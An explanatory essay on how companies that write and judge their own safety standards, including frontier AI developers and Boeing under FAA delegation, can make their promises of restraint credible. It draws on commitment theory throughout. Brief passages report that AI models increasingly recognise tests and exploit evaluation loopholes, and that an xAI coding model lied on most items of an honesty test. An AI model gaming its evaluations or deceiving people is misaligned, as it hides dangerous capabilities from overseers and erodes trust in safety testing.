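# How companies that set their own safety standards can bind themselves to keep them

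## What goes wrong when a company judges its product by its own safety standard?

Some companies build a technology, write the safety standard for it and decide whether their own product passes. The developers of the most advanced artificial intelligence (AI), including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, largely work this way. Older industries share parts of this arrangement. Aircraft makers, for instance, certify much of their own design work, though governments write the rules.

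A company that sets its own standard can cheat on it. It can also change its mind about the standard, which may matter more because it doesn't require lying. Self-binding means taking a step now that makes it harder to act differently later, or adds a penalty for doing so. Companies have tried this in many ways, from publishing their rules to giving someone else a veto over their decisions. Not every such promise deserves belief, and there is a body of theory on when one does.

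### Three roles in one company

Suppose a company writes the safety standard for its own portable electric heater, builds the heater, and certifies it before it goes on sale by testing it and declaring that it passes. The standard says the casing must never get hot enough to burn a child's hand or set fire to a curtain. The design turns out to run hot, and a redesign would take four months and cost the company its winter sales.

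The company can get the heater into the shops without falsifying any data. It can write a lax standard, allowing the casing to reach 95°C when a cautious engineer would have set the limit at 70°C. It can choose a convenient test, running the heater for twenty minutes on a tiled floor when customers will leave it on all night beside a bed. Or it can interpret the results generously. If two heaters out of ten overheat and someone remembers that the thermometer on those two had been unreliable, the report can record eight passes and no failures. In all three cases, the buyer sees the same label on the box.

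Each of these choices has a reasonable explanation, since short tests are cheaper and thermometers do fail. But the people who make every doubtful call would lose a winter's sales by being strict, so their errors favor the product and do not cancel out.

Engineers and regulators use the term "conformity assessment" for the process of showing that a product meets requirements. *ABC's of Conformity Assessment* (Carnahan and Phelps, 2018), a primer from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), divides it into steps much like those above. An assessor gathers evidence by testing, inspection or audit, someone decides whether the evidence is good enough, and someone issues an attestation, the formal statement that the product conforms. The value of that statement depends on the assessor's impartiality and competence, and on whether the standard was adequate. In the primer's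 example, a standard for a coffee pot that covers the cord but not the heating element will not achieve electrical safety, even if the laboratory is honest.

Changing who does the testing does not fix a bad standard. Gallagher raises this objection in *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, against proposals that would only send auditors into AI companies. If a company designed its rules to be easy, an auditor who checks the company against them will probably report, correctly, that it passed.

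### Who does the checking

NIST classifies assessors by their stake in the sale. In first-party assessment, the supplier or manufacturer checks the product. In second-party assessment, the purchaser or user checks it, as when a hotel chain tries out the heater before ordering five thousand. In third-party assessment, the check is done by a body that is independent of both and has no interest in the transactions between them. Governments have a separate role where regulation applies.

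Self-certification, in which a company declares that its own product meets a safety standard, is ordinary practice. *U.S. Conformity Assessment System*, a guide from the American National Standards Institute (ANSI), lists the "supplier's declaration of conformity" among the usual first-party approaches in the United States, along with first-party testing and inspection. ANSI names third-party testing as a suitable approach for products where the risks of non-compliance are high.

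A manufacturer that declares its own product compliant is usually judging it against a standard that someone else wrote. Carnahan and Phelps cite the international definition of a standard as a document "established by consensus and approved by a recognized body". A policy that one company drafts and approves for itself doesn't meet this definition. An AI company that certifies its model against such a policy goes well beyond what an ordinary manufacturer does, because it sets the requirements as well as judging whether its product meets them.

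There are decent reasons to let a company judge its product by its own safety standard. The company knows the most about the product, and regulators are slow. Gallagher, a critic of the arrangement, grants that the companies had the deepest technical understanding of their systems and that conventional regulation could not keep pace. Outside expertise is also scarce in a young field. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) reflects this in its commitment to have third parties evaluate certain models "when available and feasible".

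Wildeford makes a fuller case for voluntary commitments in *The promises and perils of voluntary commitments for AI safety*. He argues that rules written before anyone understands the harm can backfire, citing US environmental reviews that have delayed clean energy projects for years. Voluntary commitments let lawmakers draw on practices that have already worked, and aviation rules grew in part out of practices that airlines had first adopted by choice. Courts can also use them, because common practice among careful companies helps determine what counts as negligence. Wildeford also identifies weaknesses. A company can withdraw from a voluntary commitment at any time and may face no penalty, and rivals who skip the precautions gain an advantage. Aviation also had decades to turn voluntary practices into law, while there may be only a few years to do the same for AI.

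The argument from knowledge is sound within limits, but companies sometimes use it to justify too much. Knowing the heater's wiring better than anyone else qualifies a company to design tests, but gives it no special standing to decide how many burned hands are acceptable. That knowledge also does not mean that one organisation must hold every role. American companies keep their own accounts, as Gallagher points out, but a separate nonprofit, the Financial Accounting Standards Board, writes the accounting rules, and a federal regulator oversees the board.

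### AI safety frameworks

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models of its day. The companies that build these models judge them by a safety framework, a published policy that sets out which dangerous capabilities the company tests for and what protections it then requires. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, introduced the idea in 2023. Anthropic published the first framework that September, which it called its Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP). At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies promised governments that they would each publish a framework, and four more made the same promise later.

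By December 2025, twelve companies had published frontier AI safety policies, according to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025): Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Magic, Naver, Meta, G42, Cohere, Microsoft, Amazon, xAI and NVIDIA. METR's index of these policies, *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, lists six signatories without one, including Mistral AI and Zhipu AI.

Most frameworks are based on a capability threshold, a level of ability at which a model would pose a severe risk unless the company added protections. In OpenAI's framework, for example, a model reaches the "High" threshold in biology and chemistry if it can give a novice with basic technical training meaningful help in creating a known biological or chemical threat, compared with the tools available in 2021. OpenAI must then have safeguards in place before it releases the model. At the higher "Critical"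 threshold, it must also have safeguards in place during development, and must halt development until it has worked out what they should be. The framework addresses harms on the scale of thousands of people killed or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

There are two kinds of protection. The first is security for the model weights, the numbers that a model learns in training and that determine how it operates. A thief who copies them can run the model without the company's controls. The second is safeguards on use, such as training the model to refuse dangerous requests and watching for users who try to get around the refusals. When a company releases a model, it usually publishes a system card, which describes the tests it ran and the protections it applied.

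The frameworks differ in how much they commit a company to. All twelve in METR's comparison include safeguards on deployment and some form of accountability. Nine set capability thresholds, nine state conditions for halting deployment, and eight for halting development. California now requires large developers to publish a framework and comply with it, but lets them choose the thresholds. OpenAI (2026) published a second document, the Frontier Governance Framework, in response to this law and European rules, and kept the Preparedness Framework as the foundation of its own practice.

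Under OpenAI's framework, the chief executive, or a person the chief executive designates, makes all final decisions about whether to release a model, including whether to accept any remaining risk. A Safety Advisory Group of company insiders reviews the evidence and makes recommendations. The company's leadership appoints the group's members for one-year terms. The framework explicitly allows leadership to decide without the group, which has no power to "filibuster". The board of directors may reverse a decision.

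According to METR's excerpts from other companies' frameworks, the final decision belongs to executive officers or their delegates at Microsoft, senior leadership at Amazon, "a leadership team" at Meta, the chief scientist at Cohere (by delegation from the chief executive), and the board or its risk committee at Naver. None of these frameworks gives anyone outside the company a veto.

The company also controls its in-house assessors. In August 2026 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded its preparedness team, which assessed catastrophic risks, but OpenAI says the team still exists (Constantin, *OpenAI preparedness team*, 2026). Either way, OpenAI had the power to decide whether to keep the team. OpenAI has also added checks. Its *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) describes a safety review before a model moves from research to use by staff, and another before release.

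Every way of bending the heater's certificate has a counterpart when a company judges its product by its own standard, and there is more room for judgement. The company can change the standard itself. Anthropic issued nine versions of its policy between September 2023 and July 2026, according to the changelog in its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), and the February 2026 rewrite dropped the core commitment to pause. A much smaller change shows more clearly how this works. In 2024, according to Anthropic's (2026) own history of the policy, the company finished a round of tests three days after its three-month deadline. It disclosed the lapse, judged the risk minimal, and lengthened the interval to six months so that testers would not have to rush. The change was probably sensible, but a company under an outside standard could not have made it on its own.

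Testing has become less reliable, even for a company that wants accurate results. In the second International AI Safety Report, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) found that models more often distinguish tests from real use and exploit loopholes in evaluations, so dangerous capabilities could go undetected before release. Test results therefore require more interpretation. Anthropic wrote in February 2026 that ruling out that a model had reached one of its thresholds for automated AI research required assessments "more subjective than we would like".

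A company's conflict of interest can bias its subjective assessments. Holden Karnofsky, who helped design Anthropic's original policy, said that it created "an enormous amount of pressure to declare our systems lack relevant capabilities"; Gallagher quotes him, and adds that he does not believe the company made unreasonable calls as a result. Even a numerical threshold may leave room for judgment. In August 2025 xAI adopted a rule against deploying any model that lied more than half the time on MASK, a test of honesty. A week later, according to Gallagher, it released a coding model that had lied 71.9% of the time, on the grounds that the threshold did not apply to coding models.

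Companies do sometimes reach unfavorable judgments about their own products. OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, from September 2026, declared that its Astra model met the Critical threshold for cybersecurity, the first model the company had placed at that level. OpenAI had already paused two weeks of training and was holding back its largest planned run of reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward), according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training*. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reported that new monitoring added a compute overhead of about 20%. OpenAI published its finding voluntarily, despite the delays and extra computing. Still, it was rewriting the framework in the same weeks as its models approached or crossed the framework's thresholds. OpenAI said the changes would tighten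 the framework, but outsiders had no say in whether they would.

### Remedies, and what would count as success

Four remedies come up most often. A company can publish its rules and test results so that outsiders can compare them with what it does. It can have outside advisers and evaluators examine the product or the decision, in some cases as embedded evaluators with access similar to an employee's. It can require each of several parties to approve a release. It can also openly release the technology itself, such as its code or a model's weights, so that others can inspect, run and change it. Some companies have also changed who owns or controls them, and industries have tried inspection by peers and enforcement by law.

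It is easy to judge self-binding arrangements too generously. A company can publish a framework, appoint advisers and hold review meetings while releasing exactly what it would have released anyway, on the same day. An arrangement succeeds when the company makes a sacrifice it would not otherwise have made, such as delaying a release, losing a customer or withholding a product. The sacrifice is not necessarily wise, because a heater maker bound to a foolish standard would make it for no benefit.

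The second half of the definition is harder to establish. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, by Zvi, describes an exchange in which Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, answered a critic by listing decisions that had required the company to give something up, including delaying a model and strictly filtering biological content. Amodei acknowledged that one could suggest an ulterior motive for each. Zvi accepts that the company gave up a lot but thinks other considerations forced several of the decisions.

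A more recent decision raises the same problem. Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that Anthropic postponed training its next frontier model by at least six weeks and moved more than 100 additional employees to safety work. Six weeks is a real sacrifice, since Amodei estimates that only a few months often separate the leading American companies. But he described the delay as a proactive choice, not a response to an incident, made to meet a standard the company had just raised for itself. The decision reflects well on the people in charge in late 2026, but it is weak evidence that the company was bound, because the same people could have chosen not to wait.

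## When is a company's promise to restrain itself believable?

The people who postponed Anthropic's training run in late 2026 could have decided to go ahead, and outsiders can only guess how close they came. Since the 1950s, economists and political theorists have studied what separates a promise like this from one that others can rely on. Most of their answers focus on when keeping the promise becomes expensive, and much less on whether the company was sincere when it made the promise.

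### Good plans that nobody carries out

Kydland and Prescott (1977), in *Rules Rather than Discretion*, showed that even a well-meaning and well-informed planner will abandon the best plan. Suppose a government wants no houses in a flood plain and announces that it will never build levees there. If people believed this, they would build elsewhere. But they can see that once houses are there, the government will prefer building levees to letting them flood. So they build houses in the flood plain, and army engineers then build the levees.

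The government in this story is honest and plans ahead. When it makes the announcement, its future policy still affects where people build. Once they have built, it can only decide whether to protect them. In the mathematics, the best plan includes a term for the effect of the later policy on people's earlier choices. A government choosing afresh leaves that term out because those choices have already been made, so its policy matches the best plan only if the term is zero.

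A company that promises to halt before a dangerous release may later have little reason to keep its promise. In the first year, the promise attracts cautious customers, staff who would not otherwise have joined, and perhaps gentler regulation. Three years later, the company already has these benefits. Unless breaking the promise would make it lose some of them, it will consider only what it would lose by halting.

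Being free to change a policy can also hurt whoever has that freedom. In Kydland and Prescott's main example, a government can lower unemployment only by producing more inflation than people expect, but people come to expect the higher inflation. A government that picks the best policy each year therefore ends up with high inflation and no less unemployment than it would have had with stable prices. A company can likewise benefit from binding itself if customers or staff would otherwise refuse to deal with it.

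### Making a promise costly to break

The general way to make a promise believable is to give up some freedom of choice irreversibly and in plain view, as Schelling (1956) described in *An Essay on Bargaining*. His example is a buyer who would pay up to $20,000 for a house but wants the seller to believe that he will stop at $16,000. Saying so achieves little. But if he first makes an enforceable bet with a third party, under which he forfeits $5,000 if he pays more than $16,000, he changes his own incentives and need only show the seller the contract. Schelling also saw that the seller could offer the third party a modest sum to cancel the bet, and that the third party would have reason to accept because he would otherwise collect nothing.

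A promise is more believable when the person making it has a way to bind themselves to it. Schelling describes a kidnapper who would like to free his prisoner, and a prisoner who would gladly promise not to inform on him. Both may want that promise to be binding but find no way to make it so. Corporations can bind themselves more easily because people can sue them. The right to be sued sounds like a burden, but a firm without it would have trouble borrowing money or signing contracts.

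A company can stake its reputation on a promise that no court will enforce. Klein and Leffler (1981), in *The Role of Market Forces in Assuring Contractual Performance*, worked out when that is enough. They assumed that buyers share information at no cost, so a firm that cheats one customer loses all future sales of high-quality goods. If the price only just covers the cost of good work, firms still cheat, because they have no extra profit to lose. Customers foresee this and refuse to pay for quality they cannot check. Firms stay honest only if the price includes a premium that, added up over all future sales and discounted to the present, is worth more than the one-time gain from cheating.

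A company can also put something valuable in another party's hands. Williamson (1985), in *The Economic Institutions of Capitalism*, calls this a hostage. A supplier who builds equipment for a single customer loses that investment if the customer cancels. If the customer posts a bond of the same value and forfeits it by canceling, the supplier can afford to charge less. But the supplier might contrive a breach to keep the bond. Williamson therefore suggests that a king who cherishes two daughters equally should hand over the ugly one, because the captor has less to gain by keeping her.

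Hostages also fail if the holder overestimates what they are worth to the giver. In *The Hostage Problem*, Friedman tells how John Marshal gave his son William to King Stephen as security for a promised surrender, then brought in supplies and hired troops. When Stephen threatened to kill the boy, Marshal replied that he still had the hammer and anvil to forge more sons, and Stephen could not bring himself to carry out the threat.

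Rulers have made their promises more believable by giving up power. In 1617 James I of England borrowed about £100,000 for one year at 10%. He paid the first year's interest but demanded that the lenders renew the loan, and they did not get their principal back until 1628. North and Weingast (1989), in *Constitutions and Commitment*, argue that the Glorious Revolution of 1688 ended this kind of conduct because the Crown could no longer alter the terms without the consent of Parliament, which represented people with wealth to protect, or dismiss judges at will. Parliament had also helped to dethrone two kings, so its threat to remove another was credible. In return, the new king got enough tax revenue to fight a major war against France. Government debt rose from about £1 million in 1688 to nearly £17 million in 1697, while the interest rate on long-term loans fell from 14% in the early 1690s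 to between 6% and 8% at the end of the decade.

Historians dispute how much of this came from the constitution. Sussman and Yafeh, in *Constitutions and Commitment*, found that the risk premium on British government debt stayed high and even rose in the decades after 1688. Other critics, according to *Was the Glorious Revolution a Constitutional Watershed?* (2012), think the most important reforms came gradually before the revolution. The growth in lending still needs an explanation, since these lenders were not forced to lend, as the Stuarts' lenders had been. But the case is weaker evidence than the early interest rates suggest, and it does not show that giving up power brings cheap credit quickly.

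### Breaking a promise and rewriting it

In a simple model with invented numbers, a company has promised not to release a product until it passes a demanding safety test. Breaking the promise would gain it $500 million. There is a 30% chance that someone notices, and if they do, the company loses $1 billion in customers, staff and legal costs. The expected cost of breaking the promise is 0.3 × $1 billion = $300 million, which is less than the gain, so the company breaks it.

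If the company now publishes the promise and its test results, the chance that someone notices a breach rises to 0.8. The expected cost of a breach rises to 800, so the company keeps its promise. Detection need not be certain. *Quality-Ensuring Profits* extends Klein and Leffler's argument to buyers who spot flaws only some of the time, and finds that firms may still keep quality up to avoid losing the buyers who would notice.

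But suppose the company may also rewrite the promise, at a cost of 100 for management time and a week of bad press. Rewriting gains it 400 overall, while breaking the promise would lose it 300, so it rewrites. Nobody has lied, and the published rule matches the company's conduct at every moment. In general the promise holds only if

gain < the smaller of (chance of detection × penalty) and (cost of amending).

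The strength of a promise is therefore the cost of breaking it or the cost of amending it, whichever is lower. Publication raised the cost of breaking this promise to 800, but its strength was only 100 because amending it cost 100. If the company raises the cost of amending it to 1,000, its strength rises to 800. Raising that cost further adds nothing, because breaking the promise is now cheaper.

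Then a rival announces a competing product, which raises the gain from an early release from 500 to 900, and the promise is again not believable. It would become believable only if the chance of detection exceeded 0.9 or the penalty exceeded 1,125. If the gain reached 1,200, even certain detection would not be enough at the old penalty.

A race can also make the penalty matter less to a company. Suppose the loss of 1,000 consists of 100 a year forever, discounted at 10% a year. A company that expects the race to end within three years, and cares about nothing after that, counts only about 250 of it. The expected loss from a breach falls to 200, so the company breaks its promise even for the original gain of 500. North and Weingast describe the same effect among kings who feared for their survival in a war. These kings gave little weight to future loans and defaulted on the ones they had.

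Klein and Leffler's model assumes that managers don't value honesty for its own sake, though many do. It also treats the company as a single decision-maker, but employees who joined because of a promise may fight to keep it. Managers' honesty and employees' commitment would both make a company more likely to keep its promise than the model predicts, but outsiders have a hard time measuring either in advance.

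### Four questions to ask of any arrangement

Based on the model, outsiders can judge a company's promise to restrain itself by asking whether they can see a breach, who can punish it, whether the punisher shares the company's interests, and who can change the rule.

It is hard to tell when a vague promise has been broken. Schelling gives the example of the Economic Cooperation Administration, the American agency that ran the Marshall Plan, which declared in 1950 that it would give more aid to countries with sound policies and less to the others. It had not set the base amounts, so nobody could later tell whether it had added or subtracted anything. Schelling's remedy is to attach the promise to something visible, even if that is only a stand-in for what people care about. A company can promise to run a named test and publish the score by a certain date, which outsiders can check more easily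 than a promise to test thoroughly. However, the company may then aim to improve its score instead of safety.

*Parchment and Politics* asks what could hold powerful people to rules that go against their immediate interests, as the ropes held Ulysses. A company that breaks a voluntary promise does face some penalties. A reader commenting on the Center for AI Safety's newsletter lists several: the company looks hypocritical to the public, regulators and its own employees, it may face claims for deceptive advertising or misleading shareholders, and it may struggle to dismantle teams and procedures it has already built. Most of these penalties fall more heavily on a company that breaks a promise secretly than on one that openly announces a new policy, so they do less to deter companies from amending their promises.

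A rule's other safeguards can become irrelevant if the company it binds has the power to change it. North and Weingast observe that a rule has very different effects when a ruler can readily revise it than when he cannot. After 1688 the Crown could still change the terms of a loan, but it had to persuade people who stood to lose by the change.

The best party to punish a company for breaking its promise is one that loses from the breach and gains nothing from a false alarm. Stasavage (2002), in *Credible commitment in early modern Europe*, revises North and Weingast by arguing that adding veto holders can make a government's promises more credible, but that the effect depends on the structure of partisan interests. A Parliament dominated by landowners might have welcomed a default, because their taxes serviced the debt. Similarly, shareholders who profit from an early release are poorly suited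 to enforcing a company's promise to delay it. A rival is also a poor choice because it gains from any finding of breach, true or false, like a supplier who holds a bond and contrives a breach to keep it.

### The case against binding

All of this assumes that the promise is worth keeping. Binding a company more tightly to a bad promise makes it more likely to do the wrong thing. A company that wrote its rules in 2023 knew little about the models it would be testing in 2026. If it promised to publish every test result, it might later have to publish instructions for an attack. If it promised to stop training at a certain score, and that score turned out not to indicate danger, it would stop for no benefit, and a less careful rival might take the lead.

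Kydland and Prescott don't answer this objection, because they assume a planner who already knows how policy works and what society wants. They note that a rule can allow for uncertainty by depending on observable events, but someone has to list those events in advance. Williamson thinks nobody can do this fully in a long or complex contract. Many events are unforeseeable, and the adjustments planned for foreseeable ones often prove mistaken once people know more. Rigid rules also create the pressure on assessors that Karnofsky described at Anthropic and gave as one reason for looser commitments.

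A firmer commitment can also change who takes part. *What shall we do with the bad dictator?* (Larcom, Sarr and Willems, 2014) analyzes the international community's stronger commitment to prosecuting dictators since it set up the International Criminal Court. The commitment deters war crimes, but it also selects for worse dictators. And if a dictator behaves so badly that leaving him in place would do more harm than breaking the commitment, the international community will still grant him amnesty. By analogy, strict promises could discourage careful people from entering an industry while reckless ones carry on, and could still give way in the extreme cases they were written for. The analogy is loose, since companies can also win customers and staff by making promises, but it shows a drawback that the simple model leaves out.

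Whether a promise is believable also depends on whom it binds. Ulysses had his crew tie him to the mast so that he could hear the Sirens without steering toward them, and they refused to untie him when he ordered it. The philosopher Spinoza compared him to kings who instruct their judges to disregard any royal command that breaks established law. The social theorist Jon Elster examined the view that constitutions are a form of self-binding in *Ulysses Unbound* (2000), and by then had largely turned against it. He cites the historian Jens Arup Seip's remark that political actors only try to bind other people, never themselves. Elster calls this too stark, but closer to the truth than the idea that constitutions are essentially self-binding. He points out that Ulysses restrained his rowers too, by putting wax in their ears.

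Founders who write their views on risk into a company's charter bind successors who may know more than they did. If they also turn their own practices into an industry standard, they can burden competitors who never agreed to it. Holmes (1988), in *Precommitment and the Paradox of Democracy*, raises a version of this complaint about nations, asking why a framework from two centuries ago should have such power over people today. In AI, the same question may arise after only two years.

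In *Ulysses Unbound*, Pelc (2026) describes asking his graduate students how the shipmates know which Ulysses to trust, the one who ordered them to tie him to the mast or the one who later begs to be released. The answer is fairly easy because everyone knows what the Sirens do. When a company asks to loosen its safety rule after three years, it may have given in to temptation or it may have learned something, and it will give the same reasons in either case. A rule that blocks every change would keep the company from giving in to temptation, but also from acting on what it has learned, while letting the company decide for itself would allow both.

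### Escape clauses, expiry dates and procedures

A company can write exceptions into its promise. Schelling warns that any visible loophole weakens a commitment, and that if the commitment's limits are vague, everyone will find reasons not to enforce it. But an escape clause need not be a loophole. Williamson quotes a 32-year coal supply contract between the Nevada Power Company and the Northwest Trading Company that let either side ask for new terms if unforeseen events made the old ones unfair. A base price that differed from the market price by more than 10% counted as a hardship. If the two sides could not agree within 60 days, the dispute went to arbitration. The clause relied on evidence that both sides could check, and neither side could release itself from the contract.

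AI Lab Watch, a site that tracks AI companies' commitments, recommends conditional promises for measures that would be costly and ineffective if only one company took them. A company would commit to act if it were assured that all the other leading developers would too, and would explain how it could get that assurance. This removes the fear of acting alone, but a single defection can release every company if each may drop its safeguards once any rival does. And if each company judges for itself whether a rival has defected, it can amend its promise with almost no penalty.

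Another reply is to give the promise an expiry date. A promise that lapses after two years limits the harm a mistaken rule can do, and the company must then defend renewing it or dropping it. But the company can also simply wait for it to lapse. If it wants to release a product two months before the expiry date, keeping its word delays the release by only two months. Short promises are easy to keep and restrain little, while longer ones bring back the problem of ignorance. Concern for reputation can also weaken as the expiry date approaches. Williamson cites a model by Lester Telser in which agreements that rely only on the threat of ending the relationship fail if everyone knows the final date. Nobody has a reason to behave well in the last round, so nobody has one in the round before, and so on back to the start. A company that expects to make further promises after the first one lapses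 has more to lose by breaking it.

The most promising reply is to commit to a procedure for changing the standard and leave the outcome open. Holmes defends constitutions this way. According to the reading notes on adambrown.info, he argues that later generations, by accepting an inherited constitution, safeguard the procedures they need for democratic deliberation. A company could keep the freedom to change its safety threshold, but promise to give 90 days' notice, publish its reasons and obtain the consent of a body it does not control. It could then still correct a mistaken threshold, but if it had merely given in to temptation, it would have to convince a body that had not.

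Requiring a company to give notice before it amends its promise makes amending harder, because customers, staff and regulators have time to object before the change takes effect. How much harder depends on how strongly those people are willing and able to resist. Requiring consent can make amending much harder still, but only if the people who must consent would sometimes refuse. If the company can replace them when they refuse, amending the promise is little harder than replacing them.

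## What happened when aircraft makers certified their own designs?

An American aircraft maker needs the government's approval before airlines can carry passengers in a new design, but the aircraft maker employs most of the people who check the design. While Boeing was developing the 737 MAX, some of these employees raised doubts about a system that later played a central part in two crashes, but their doubts never reached the government. Boeing had less freedom than an AI company has under its own safety framework, because the government wrote the rules and could refuse approval.

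### Company employees who act for the government

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) writes the safety rules and issues a type certificate to each design that meets them. Before it issues a certificate, someone has to find that each system on the aircraft complies with the relevant rules. The law lets the FAA delegate these findings to qualified people outside the agency, and the agency has done so for more than 50 years.

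*The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure, 2020), a report by the committee's Democratic staff, describes how the FAA changed the way it delegates certification work. The FAA used to appoint individual engineers, some company employees and others independent consultants, and each dealt regularly with a contact at the agency. In 2005 it created Organization Designation Authorization (ODA), under which it authorizes a whole company. An experienced company then appoints the individuals itself, with little FAA involvement. Boeing had about 1,500 of these "authorized representatives", who acted for the FAA but were supervised and paid by Boeing.

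The FAA kept the power to issue the type certificate, audit Boeing's work and remove a representative, though it seldom removed anyone. It also decided which findings to make itself, planning to delegate well-understood, low-risk work and keep anything novel or critical to safety. By 2018, four American manufacturers were approving about 94% of the certification activities for their own aircraft.

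The FAA office that oversaw Boeing had about 45 staff, including 24 engineers, only six of whom were senior. Boeing managers and advisers acted as intermediaries between the representatives and the FAA's specialists to limit the number of inquiries.

### How MCAS grew

Boeing developed the 737 MAX under heavy pressure to compete with Airbus's new A320neo. A main goal was to let pilots of the previous 737 switch to the MAX without simulator training. But the MAX had larger engines, mounted higher and further forward, which changed how the aircraft handled with its nose high. Engine thrust could push the nose up further, toward a stall, in which the wings lose lift.

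Boeing first tried attaching small metal vanes to the wings. When that didn't work well enough, it added software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS). If a sensor showed that the wings were meeting the air at too steep an angle, MCAS moved the horizontal stabilizer, a surface on the tail, to push the nose down. It did this without a command from the pilots.

In November 2012 a Boeing test pilot in a simulator took more than ten seconds to respond when MCAS activated by mistake, and judged the result "catastrophic". The FAA assumed in its guidance that pilots would deal with a similar fault within four seconds. Boeing cited the test in internal documents for years, and four authorized representatives knew of it. No rule required them to tell the FAA, and the House committee found no evidence that anyone did.

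The following June, a group of Boeing employees worried that presenting MCAS as a new function might bring "a greater certification and training impact". They decided to keep using the name MCAS inside the company but describe it to outsiders as an addition to an existing system called speed trim. An authorized representative agreed to this plan.

MCAS was originally meant for high speeds and could move the stabilizer by at most 0.6 degrees. On March 30, 2016, the program's leaders approved a version that also worked at low speeds and could move it by 2.5 degrees. A few hours later, Boeing's chief technical pilot for the 737 asked the FAA for permission to take MCAS out of the flight manual. The FAA official who agreed did not know about the redesign. The committee could not determine whether the pilot knew about it.

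The aircraft had two sensors for measuring the angle, but MCAS relied on only one at a time. Boeing had already built a more cautious version for an Air Force tanker. That version used two sensors, moved the stabilizer only once per activation, and switched off if the pilot pulled back on the stick. In December 2015 an engineer serving as an authorized representative asked whether MCAS on the MAX was vulnerable to a single sensor failing. The same engineer raised another concern in June 2016, after a test pilot struggled against repeated activations. A colleague wrote, incorrectly, that MCAS would shut down if the sensor was faulty. Participants in a review meeting then found "no real requirement violation" and saw no need to redesign MCAS to handle a faulty sensor.

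Boeing denies hiding MCAS. It told the committee that its employees had repeatedly described MCAS to the FAA as new, disclosed that it would now work at low speeds, and flown the expanded version with FAA staff on board or watching. The committee accepted that Boeing had disclosed some of this. But Boeing did not update the certification plans after the redesign, and the information went to separate groups within the FAA that did not put it together. A review team commissioned by the FAA concluded that if the agency's specialists had fully understood MCAS, they would probably have demanded a separate paper on it. None of the 88 such papers in the FAA's files on the MAX was about MCAS.

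Meanwhile, the FAA was delegating more of the certification work to Boeing. It delegated 28 of 87 tasks at first, and 79 of 91 by November 2016. It had kept approval of two safety analyses that covered MCAS, but delegated one in December 2016 and the other in January 2017. It certified the MAX on March 8, 2017.

On October 29, 2018, a faulty sensor on Lion Air flight 610 set off MCAS more than 20 times. The aircraft crashed into the Java Sea 13 minutes after leaving Jakarta, killing all 189 people on board. The same aircraft had nearly crashed the day before, but a third pilot who happened to be riding in the cockpit told the crew which switches would stop the stabilizer. On March 10, 2019, another false reading set off MCAS on Ethiopian Airlines flight 302, which crashed six minutes after takeoff and killed 157 people. The FAA grounded the MAX three days later, after China, the European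 Union and Canada had done so.

After the first crash, the FAA reviewed its certification of MCAS. A draft of that review identified gaps in what Boeing had provided but no "noncompliances". The Transportation Department's inspector general also concluded that Boeing and the FAA had followed the established process (*Weaknesses in FAA's Certification and Delegation Processes Hindered Its Oversight of the 737 MAX 8*, 2021). The FAA's guidance did not adequately cover new technology in existing models, and the MAX was the twelfth variant of an aircraft first certified in 1967. An independent engineer using the same rules and documents might well have passed MCAS too.

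Boeing did break the rules in a related case. The approved design included a warning for when the two sensors disagreed, but the warning did not work on most of the MAX fleet. Boeing knew this in 2017 and kept delivering the aircraft. An authorized representative who also knew did not tell the FAA.

### Pressure on the representatives

In November 2016, four months before the FAA certified the MAX, Boeing surveyed its authorized representatives. A whistleblower later gave the results to the House committee. Of the more than 520 people who took part, 39% said they had perceived undue pressure, and 80% of those had encountered it more than once. The survey also found that 29% were worried about the consequences of reporting such pressure. In their comments, respondents mentioned heavy workloads, tight schedules and confusion about their dual role.

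Only about a third of the representatives answered, and those who had felt pressure may have been more likely to respond. But even if none of the others had felt pressure, more than one in eight of all the representatives would have. Boeing's chief executive at the time, Dennis Muilenburg, stressed that 97% of respondents understood how to report undue pressure, but that is weak reassurance when so many of them feared the consequences of reporting it. The committee did not examine other manufacturers, so it is harder to say how unusual Boeing was.

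The survey also doesn't show why particular representatives kept quiet about MCAS. Some may have accepted their colleagues' answers, and they had no duty to pass on every concern. A representative who focuses mainly on whether a design meets the written requirements can miss a serious danger even if no one pressures them.

The FAA had already seen signs of a conflict of interest. In December 2015 it settled 13 enforcement cases and investigations involving Boeing, after finding that some employees who were supposed to represent the FAA had represented the company instead. Boeing paid $12 million and faced up to $24 million more if it failed to improve. It made more than $80 billion in gross profits over the years when most of the violations occurred. The Washington Post reported in 2019 that Boeing had missed some of its obligations under the settlement and that the FAA had not imposed the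 further penalties.

Government employees felt pressure as well. In an FAA survey that ended in February 2020, 56% of respondents in the aircraft certification service thought that outside pressure interfered with safety decisions. Only a quarter of the staff invited responded. But the committee also documented cases in which FAA managers overruled their own specialists and sided with Boeing, including one about lightning protection on the 787. Having the FAA make every finding itself would therefore not have removed the pressure.

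### Why delegation had seemed to work

The case for delegation is strong. In the two decades before the first MAX crash, the rate of passenger deaths on American commercial flights fell by 95%, according to FAA figures that the House committee cites. From 2010 to 2018, American airlines had one passenger fatality. Company employees made many of the certification findings throughout that time. Aviation authorities in other countries also delegate.

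The FAA also could not easily replace them. *FAA Gives Boeing Back The Power To Declare New 737 MAX And 787 Jets Safe* (2026), an article on the aviation blog View from the Wing, reports that the FAA has roughly 400 certification engineers, while Boeing has 40,000 to 45,000 engineers. Even a much larger FAA would depend on the manufacturer to explain how a new system works.

The safety record is better evidence for delegation in general than for ODA, the form that Boeing used. ODA took full effect only in 2009, so many of the aircraft in the record had designs approved under earlier arrangements. Flying also became safer for reasons unrelated to who approved the designs, such as better pilot training. Boeing's 787 had serious trouble under ODA before the MAX did. In 2013, batteries on two 787s caught fire or overheated, and regulators grounded the model for more than three months. Accident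 investigators found that Boeing's safety assessment had not considered the worst effects of a battery fire, and that the FAA had missed the omission.

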